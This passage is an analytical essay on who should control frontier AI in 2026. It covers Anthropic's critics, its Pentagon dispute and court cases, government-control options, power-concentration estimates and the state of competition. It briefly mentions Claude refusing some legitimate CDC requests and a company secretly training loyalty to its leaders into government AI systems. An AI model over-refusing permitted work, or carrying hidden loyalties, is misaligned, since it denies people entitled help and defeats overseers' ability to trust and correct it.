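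The usual reply is that a careful company that stood aside would leave frontier AI to worse ones. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responds in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written under his pen name (So8res, 2026). He is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology more safely than one's competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one, to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* (If Anyone Builds It) adds that observers judge Anthropic relative to its competitors, whereas in a normal industry, being more careful than reckless rivals would not be enough.

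Anthropic has made some effort to change the circumstances. In June 2026 it called for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and in September Amodei published a three-part plan for regulation, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk received favourably. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he says he thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not good enough, which seems a fair answer to much of this dispute. It leaves open whether a careful competitor makes a race safer or only faster.

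The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the broadest protest, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and reject what they call its attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good". They accuse it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the statement challenges a gap between the company's branding and its conduct. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the organisers also accuse the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills and dropping its commitments to pause.

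*AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who objects to arrangements that rank some people above others. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside campaigners who want to pause it. Their signatures suggest that people who want very different things from AI distrust a company that appoints itself to protect them, though they would probably disagree about who should decide instead. The signatures are weak evidence about Anthropic's safety practices, which few of the signatories have studied closely.

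In September a researcher resigned and accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", and a spokesperson replied that the company had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In October Amodei defended his strategy of leading a "race to the top" by example. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited holding Mythos back for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. These replies address the charge that Anthropic behaves recklessly, but not the objection that Amodei was the one deciding.

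### Warnings that bring authority

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that AI companies gain power from their own warnings. By putting hypothetical catastrophe at the centre of public debate, he says, AI builders have made themselves humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and concentrated authority. Meanwhile, he writes, the public pays less attention to present harms, such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that some other critics see the warnings as a calculated attempt to win over investors before the companies' stock market debuts.

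A warning can serve the speaker's interests and still be true. O'Sullivan wrote four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and others have since confirmed some of the danger. Maintainers patched the flaws the model found in their software, and US officials acted on the cryptographic weaknesses. His claim about regulation also fits Anthropic poorly, since the company says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

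These replies don't defeat a narrower version of his argument, which is that the person who warns of a real danger may not be the right person to control it. A geologist who discovers that a dam is about to fail should be believed, but her discovery doesn't entitle her to govern the valley. Outsiders find it especially hard to accept the warning while rejecting the company's authority when they can judge the danger only from what the company tells them, as with the December findings.

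### When the careful founder leaves

Even people who trust today's leaders have to consider who comes next, because any arrangement that protects a careful founder from investors will also protect a successor who is less careful.

Let *c* be the chance that a future leader is careful. If investors could not interfere, a careful leader would prevent harm *G*, and a careless one would cause harm *L*. On average, this protection from investors is worth having only if *cG* > (1 − *c*)*L*, or *c* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the two harms are equal, the leader must be more likely to be careful than careless. If a careless leader would do four times as much harm as a careful one would prevent, the chance of a careful leader must exceed 80%.

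Defenders of Anthropic can reply that its trust is supposed to outlast any individual and could replace directors who chose a bad successor. The strength of this reply depends on the trustees' independence and their willingness to use their power.

An outside body with the power to forbid releases but not to order them would also keep much of the benefit without relying on the founder's successor to be careful. A careful founder could still hold a model back against investors' wishes, and the body could stop a careless leader from releasing one. Anthropic's support for a legal power to block unsafe releases is compatible with this arrangement. But the veto would not cover what a company does with models it never releases, or help an organisation that the company had wrongly refused.

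### How many people should shape the future?

Careful custodians might also be too few and too alike. *The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines how many powerholders would give the best chance of a very good long-term future. It considers a world after an intelligence explosion, in which a limited group controls the resources of space.

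In its simplest model, most powerholders are "easygoers", who would be content with a good life in our own galaxy and care little about the rest of the universe. A few are "bodhisattvas", who want to use distant resources for whatever is truly best, and a few others are "rivals", who want the same resources for something incompatible. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves a fraction *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value, or almost none if there are no bodhisattvas.

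In an example from Forethought, one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The expected value is then half the chance that a group contains at least one of either kind.

| Powerholders | Expected share of possible value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

Even if ten powerholders were all decent people, very probably none of them would want to do the most good with distant resources. A larger group can also more easily fund things that everyone values a little. If each person values a shared good at a thousandth of their own favourite project, at least 1,000 people must join before the deal benefits them all. A ruler surrounded by people who depend on him is also unlikely to hear serious disagreement, but sharing power among even ten or a hundred equals would largely solve this.

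Larger groups are also more likely to include someone who wants to cause great destruction and can. The same fear leads developers to restrict dangerous AI models. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy so much, but including the possibility lowers the model's best group size to about 10,000. Forethought's overall estimate ranges from 10,000 to a million, and the author suspects that the true optimum is higher, partly because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power.

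These figures depend heavily on guesses. Forethought's estimates for the share of bodhisattvas run from one person in four to one in a million. The model also assumes that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people do. The executives of one company are likely to be much more alike, so the table is probably too optimistic for small groups.

A developer could fairly object that deciding who may use Mythos this year does not settle who will own distant galaxies. It might also promise to make the urgent decisions now and share power later. But a developer that changed its mind could break that promise, and by then it might have AI systems that made everyone else's consent unnecessary.

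## The case for putting governments in charge

People who want governments in charge of powerful AI start from the fact that nobody can force a developer to keep a promise to share power later. An elected government does not need to make such a promise, because voters can remove it on a date set in advance by law.

Voters can remove a US president after four years, and Congress can impeach one sooner. A board can usually remove an AI company's chief executive, but the public did not choose the board. When an employer uses an AI assistant to process job applications, the applicants have no say in how the AI company trains it, but they can vote in government elections.

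Courts and legislatures can also stop a government between elections. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do it, so he gave the mills back. Americans can also sue their government for silencing them or punishing them without a hearing, but the constitutional rights they rely on seldom bind a private company.

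The last argument for government control is that AI may become a form of military power. Cotra expects every country's military to eventually depend wholly on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries. If she is right, whoever controls the best AI will control something like an army, and democracies have long insisted that armies answer to elected civilians. Parliament eventually decided that the East India Company's shareholders should not hold such power.

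This is a strong argument for letting governments overrule AI companies, but a weaker one for having governments own or run them, which would need further reasons.

### From licensing to a single national project

Supporters of government control have very different arrangements in mind.

| Arrangement | Who builds the models | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Competing companies | Which models they may release |
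| Compulsion | Competing companies | Some of the work they must do, and on what terms |
| Nationalisation | Companies that the state owns | Everything, including who runs them |
| Single national project | One organisation under state direction | Everything, with no domestic rival |

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of thinking. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd to let a startup develop superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He trusted the government's chain of command and long-tested checks and balances more than a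 chief executive's judgement. He expected the companies to work for the state much as defence contractors do, so the government might not need to buy them.

A single project could also end the race among American companies, which would leave more time for safety work. Such a project might also be easier to guard against spies. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international version, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Its member states would ban everyone else from developing the most advanced AI.

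The United States has nationalised a dangerous technology before. In 1946 Congress gave a new civilian commission ownership of nearly all the country's material for nuclear weapons and of the plants that made it, and set up a congressional committee to oversee the commission. In 1954 it let private companies build and run reactors under licence. State ownership was therefore partly reversible, and Congress decided when to begin and relax it. Nationalising AI companies would be much harder, because they have private owners, hundreds of millions of customers and, in some cases, many foreign employees, whereas the nuclear programme was a wartime project that the army already ran.

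A government can also direct a company without owning it. In February 2026 the US government threatened to do that to Anthropic.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of its conflict with Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

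US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use it in offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting AI kill without a human decision. Officials did not treat these terms as a security risk at the time. They gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

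That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new departmental platform, and officials asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

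On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to work without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, while the first implied it was a danger.

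Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began to cut Anthropic off within days.

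Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Congress had created the power to do this in 2010 because it feared that adversaries might sabotage military computer systems. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws.

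| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The government-wide ban, the ban on contractors' dealings and the designation under the 2010 law | The designation under a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Early ruling | The judge stopped the administration from enforcing its ban | The judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
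| Main ruling | For Anthropic on nearly all claims, 27 August | For the government by two votes to one, 25 September |

The split excluded Anthropic from Pentagon contracts but left it free to work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported in April. Defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had punished it without a proper hearing. Officials had claimed that Anthropic might secretly disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and argued only that it could not trust the company. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Lin's final order permanently blocked the measures but left the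 Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a security risk of the kind the 2018 law covers. He also held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

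On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that they probably would, since the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the judges overturn the September decision, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law.

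### Two complaints about unchecked power

Each side accused the other of seeking power without checks. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said the president and the American people would decide the fate of their armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". After the April ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

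Some of the evidence supports those who want governments in charge. Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Commanders in a battle can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Lin found no sign of malice, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, but the episode showed that a company's general rules could interfere with public officials' work.

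However, "veto power" overstates the control Anthropic had. It could not see the department's prompts, so it might never have known if officials had broken the terms. It also could not alter or shut down a deployed model. It had only its customer's promise and the option of not renewing the contract, and the customer could switch to another supplier.

In its October petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also warned that American companies would risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

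Anthropic's supporters in court included retired senior military officers, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025. Few of them had an obvious reason to want a software company to direct the armed forces.

The two complaints are compatible because they concern different decisions. One can believe that a general should not need a company's permission to use a weapon, and also that a company should be able to refuse a contract without the government trying to ruin it. Lin's ruling rests on roughly this distinction. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts part of it on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He grants that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty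 created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

People still disagree about whether "lawful" is a good enough limit. Suppose the law lets an agency buy people's location records without a warrant, and the agency has 50 analysts who can each follow ten people. It can then watch 500 people. If AI did the analysts' work, the agency could watch almost everyone in the country without Congress changing the law. Amodei's argument about surveillance depends on this effect, which is called institutional drift.

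But outdated law is a reason for Congress to update it, and a company's contract is a poor substitute because the company could change its mind or lose the contract to a less scrupulous rival. Defenders of elected government can reasonably say that Americans should not have to rely on Amodei's conscience for protection from mass surveillance. Anthropic can reply that its refusal is better than nothing until Congress acts.

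Whoever was right, the dispute also shows an advantage of government, which is that a lawsuit can force it to explain itself. Because Anthropic could sue, officials had to produce a record of their reasons, and anyone can now read Lin's 59-page account of why she found them inadequate. Organisations that Anthropic left out of its Mythos programme had no comparable way to make the company explain itself. But Lin's main ruling came six months after Trump's order, which many agencies had begun to obey the same day. That may be too slow if AI systems change greatly in six months.

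### How moving power to the state could concentrate it

The main objection to government control is that governments can already tax people, imprison them and send them to war, which no AI company can do. If a government also controlled the most capable AI, it would have more power than either the government or the company has now.

Elections are only a partial safeguard. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that political leaders, elected or not, could use AI to strengthen surveillance and law enforcement and subdue their opponents. Voters angry at AI companies might even elect such a leader, who could then take over the companies' models. Puel (2026), in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire*, argues that hostility to AI could bring to power people who would turn it into an instrument of absolute domination.

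Judges may also be most reluctant to intervene in the most important uses of AI. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict. Such deference is understandable in a war, but a government whose armed forces depend on AI could describe almost any dispute about AI as a matter of national security. The 1952 steel case shows that courts can resist this argument, but the September ruling suggests they will not always do so.

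A national government's mandate also comes only from its own citizens. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, but people all over the world use American AI models. When the US government barred foreigners from using Fable in June, the people who lost access could not vote against the officials responsible. From their point of view, moving the decision from Anthropic to Washington replaced one unelected authority with another. An international project would meet this objection better, but its member governments would have to agree on who runs it and trust one another not to cheat.

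The objection is strongest against a single national project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concluded that centralising development would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. The objection applies much less to licensing, because the power to forbid a release does not give officials an AI workforce of their own. They could still abuse that power, for example by refusing licences to companies that criticise them.

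### Estimates of who might end up in control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. More than half of this risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8%.

The estimates are conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on researchers solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. They therefore exclude an AI takeover and are not overall forecasts. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold would put the risk from these routes at about 12% (0.5 × 23%), with about 4 percentage points of that coming from company leaders alone.

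The inputs are the author's own judgement. nonplus combines overall gut estimates with a simple model that itself relies on gut estimates of narrower questions. The ranges are wide and there is no historical record to check the figures against, so the reasons behind them deserve more weight than the difference between 8% and, say, 12%.

The figure for companies is low mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The events of 2026 partly support this. Trump needed only a social media post to make much of the federal government drop Anthropic, and in June officials took three days to block foreigners from using Fable. However, officials were reacting to a public quarrel and a public release, and they might be much slower to notice a company building up power quietly.

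The estimated risk from companies is low because governments can stop them, so the estimates don't show that companies are safe and governments are dangerous. If citizens weakened their government to restrain its leader, the risk from companies would rise. The estimates therefore support having a government strong enough to stop a company, and other institutions strong enough to stop the head of that government.

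The two largest routes in the analysis are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. A national project might make the first less likely by helping a democracy stay ahead. But it would also put the country's best AI under the head of government from the start, so a leader who wanted to seize power would no longer need to persuade an independent company to help. Whether the project made people safer would depend on whether it reduced the first danger more than it increased the second, and nobody has measured either effect.

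### When a president and a company are allies

An alliance between an executive branch and one AI company would be especially dangerous, because each is normally an obstacle to the other. Prosecutors, regulators and the army can deter a company from seeking too much power. A president who wants too much power needs other people to carry out orders, and an AI supplier can refuse, as Anthropic did.

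If the president and the company were allies, they could agree to remove both obstacles. The president could tell officials to leave the company alone, steer contracts and computer chips towards it, and restrict its rivals on national security grounds. In return, the company could supply unrestricted models to spy on opponents or replace officials who might object. Neither side would have to break into anything or fight anyone, and many of the steps might look like ordinary industrial policy.

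Stead and Hobbs call Anthropic's quarrel with the department a "warning shot" and explain why an alliance between a company's leaders and a head of state could last. Loyal AI systems could free the company's leaders from their board and senior executives, and the head of state from generals and officials. Neither side would then have to fear its own colleagues or interference from the other.

There are some signs of closeness between the US government and the AI industry, but they fall far short of this. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Trump and leading AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment in September 2026 that leaves audits to the companies' own boards. But that agreement covered several rival companies, and the administration was still fighting one of the industry's leaders in court.

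If one supplier refuses, the president can try another, so a single refusal offers limited protection against an alliance. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to were "safety theater".

Suppose the president wants to use AI for some abusive purpose, and five companies have models good enough for it. If each has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the president will probably find a willing partner. If punishing one company frightens all five enough to lower each one's chance of refusing to 50%, the chance that all five refuse falls to about 3%. These figures are invented, but they show why the September ruling matters beyond Anthropic's own contracts.

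Nationalisation would not solve this problem. If the state owned the company, its managers would owe their jobs to the government, and a president could replace those who refused orders. Congress could give them protected terms of office, as it has for some other officials, but it would then have to defend that protection against a president with the best AI in the country.

The partners might also turn on each other. A company could train a secret loyalty to its own leaders into the government's systems, and a president could seize the company once its help was no longer needed. Fear of betrayal might keep some alliances from forming. But once an alliance had removed the other checks, a falling-out would mostly decide which partner kept the power.

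## The case that competition will keep power dispersed

An alliance between a president and an AI company would be most dangerous if the company's models stayed far ahead of everyone else's. Some researchers and many advocates of open-weight models doubt that any company can keep such a lead for long. They expect rivals to copy each advance within months, and customers to adopt AI slowly enough for those rivals to catch up. Courts and regulators would then have time to deal with abuses under ordinary law.

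### A technology that spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, present the fullest theory behind this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They accept that it may transform the economy, but they reject the idea of AI as a separate species and think people can keep control of it through institutions much like today's.

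Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion, the slow part, is when people adopt the products and organisations rearrange their work around them. Electric power took about forty years to raise factory productivity much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what the models can do.

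A lead is worth less under these conditions. Suppose a hospital group needs three years to choose, test and install an AI system, and a new model takes first place every three months. Twelve models will have led by the time the group finishes, and it can buy any that is good enough and cheap. In a follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. If so, a company whose AI took over its own research would not gain control of anything outside the company just by doing so.

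Some recent tests are consistent with this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt, no human help and about as much background information as a new employee. The best did well at coding and data analysis but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and still none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

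Software fits the theory poorly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that coding and similar tasks raised Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year by August. Programmers adopted AI within a couple of years, presumably because they could try it without a regulator's approval.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that AI's impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. Another critic, oliviahelens, in a separate piece also titled *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035 but are answering too small a question.

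The theory's more serious gap, for private power, is that slow adoption restrains only a company that needs customers. A developer that uses its best model for its own research, lobbying or trading doesn't have to wait for customers such as hospitals to adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power among the risks that matter more if AI is a normal technology, and they do not promise that power will disperse by itself. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few approved developers, partly because everyone would then depend on those few. They do not argue against all regulation. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

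### First place in 2026

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped it for about a year after March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

| 2026 | Leading model on general sale | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155 |
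| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161 |
| Early September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 164 |
| By late October | GPT-6 Astra, level with Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI and Anthropic | 169 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 |
| By 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly level with Fable 5.2 | OpenAI and Anthropic | About 174 |

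Small gaps in this table mean little because Epoch's range of uncertainty for a single model is often ten points wide. Epoch also revises its scores; it raised GPT-6 Astra's from 166 at launch to 169.

The leading model changed much more often than the leading company. Four successive OpenAI models held first place until at least mid-June, although Anthropic's Fable 5 came within 0.3 points that month. The lead then went to Anthropic, back to OpenAI and to Anthropic again before the near-tie in mid-November. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came close in October with a score of 166, but only OpenAI and Anthropic led this index at any point in the year.

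Other tests rank different models first. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October, when only selected users could try it. In November, Fable 5.2 took first place and GPT-6.2 Astra came second (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields that they consider most valuable. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering. The first GPT-6 Astra had the same weakness. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives it a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, below Fable 5.1's 167.

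Buyers therefore had a real choice throughout 2026. Cotra calls ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable".

### Three companies taking turns

Three companies can compete for first place and still hold the power between them, so this turnover doesn't show that power is dispersed. If three families took turns holding a country's presidency, each would often lose office, but nobody outside those families would be any closer to holding it.

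First place can change hands much more often than membership of the top three. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leading company has a 60% chance of losing first place in any quarter, while an outsider has a 5% chance each year of breaking into the top three. An average lead then lasts about five months, but the same three companies stay on top for an average of 20 years. Someone who looked only at who was leading would see a market that changed very often.

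Competition within the group helps customers a good deal. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at a lower price than its predecessor, charging $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) a customer sends in and $40 per million it gets back, and advertises output up to 30% faster. Nine days later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis found slightly better than Carbon and about 17% cheaper per task. Competition also limits the terms that companies can impose. A company whose assistant refuses too many reasonable requests will lose users, and the Pentagon could break with Anthropic in February partly because OpenAI was ready to sign.

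Competition does much less to limit the companies' influence over rules that apply to all of them. A safety law that costs each company the same gives none an advantage, so all may prefer a weak one, and successful lobbying by one helps the rest. The AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the big technology companies, argues that the industry has presented regulation and innovation as opposed in order to get less regulation. That is too simple for 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for federal safety rules. But both could still want rules that suit them, and customers can't make the law stricter by switching from one company to the other.

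Competition does little about secrecy either, since customers can't leave over something they don't know about. The rankings leave out models that companies keep for themselves, so a developer could sell its second-best model at a competitive price and use its best one privately without its customers knowing. Cotra suggests a law requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, with a third party to verify that they comply. She is less keen on keeping several companies evenly matched, because closer competition leaves each of them less time for safety.

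### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

Open-weight models could spread power beyond the leading companies. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies or change their rules overnight. The translator who feared losing her account could run a copy herself, or pay any of several hosting companies to do it. By August, one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. According to Cloutier and colleagues, that was twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March. They also say investors fear that models will become a commodity if open ones stay nearly as good at a fraction of the cost.

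How much protection this gives depends on how good the open-weight models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a proprietary model on public sale first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

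In June, Dborin (2026) had extended a trend line on a similar index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December, the same day as Raschka's measurement. Dborin did not believe this projection. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka's earlier figures show no steady decline either. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

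Other measures show a longer lag. A Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind and found them drastically cheaper to use. On Epoch's general index, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, scored slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months earlier. In cybersecurity, where a lead is probably most useful to anyone seeking power, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at the level of the best closed models of last spring. On Epoch's workplace tasks, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

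The followers have stayed a fairly constant two to seven months behind the leaders, depending on the test. This is good evidence that competitors can imitate a leading model, and that a company whose only advantage was its model would lose that advantage within a year. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a six-month lag could mean a much larger gap in ability if research accelerated.

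The supply of open weights also depends on a few companies' willingness to give them away. Meta published Llama 3.1 for anyone to download, but in April 2026 it offered its new Muse Spark model only as a service it runs itself. Alibaba, which has published many of its Qwen models, did the same with Qwen3.7-Max in May. Copies already downloaded remain in circulation, but nobody outside these companies can make them publish their next models.

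### Who owns the chips

*Artificial Power* (2025), a report by the AI Now Institute, mainly argues that it matters little which model is ahead. It traces the industry's power to data, computing power, skilled staff and money. Improving AI by making everything bigger favours whoever already has the most of these. A cloud company that rents computers to several AI developers gets paid whichever of them wins. At the start of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI looked like challengers to the technology giants. Two years later, AI Now's list of key players was Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI with Microsoft's backing, and Anthropic with backing from Amazon and Google.

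Nvidia dominates the chip market, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity. China is the most obvious place to look for a rival supply. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the size of one of China's largest AI sites. Cottier and Bye identified the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat they could remove, and used that to estimate how much computing equipment the buildings could hold.

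Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The true figure for Horinger could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000, which would make the share between 3% and 12%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's cost so far at $6.4 billion, which gives some idea of what a newcomer would have to spend to reach even that share of the leader's capacity.

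This gap limits how far open weights can disperse power. If two organisations download the same model and each copy needs one H100-equivalent to run, the one with Horinger's chips could have 81,000 copies working at once, and the one with Colossus 2's chips could have about 1.1 million.

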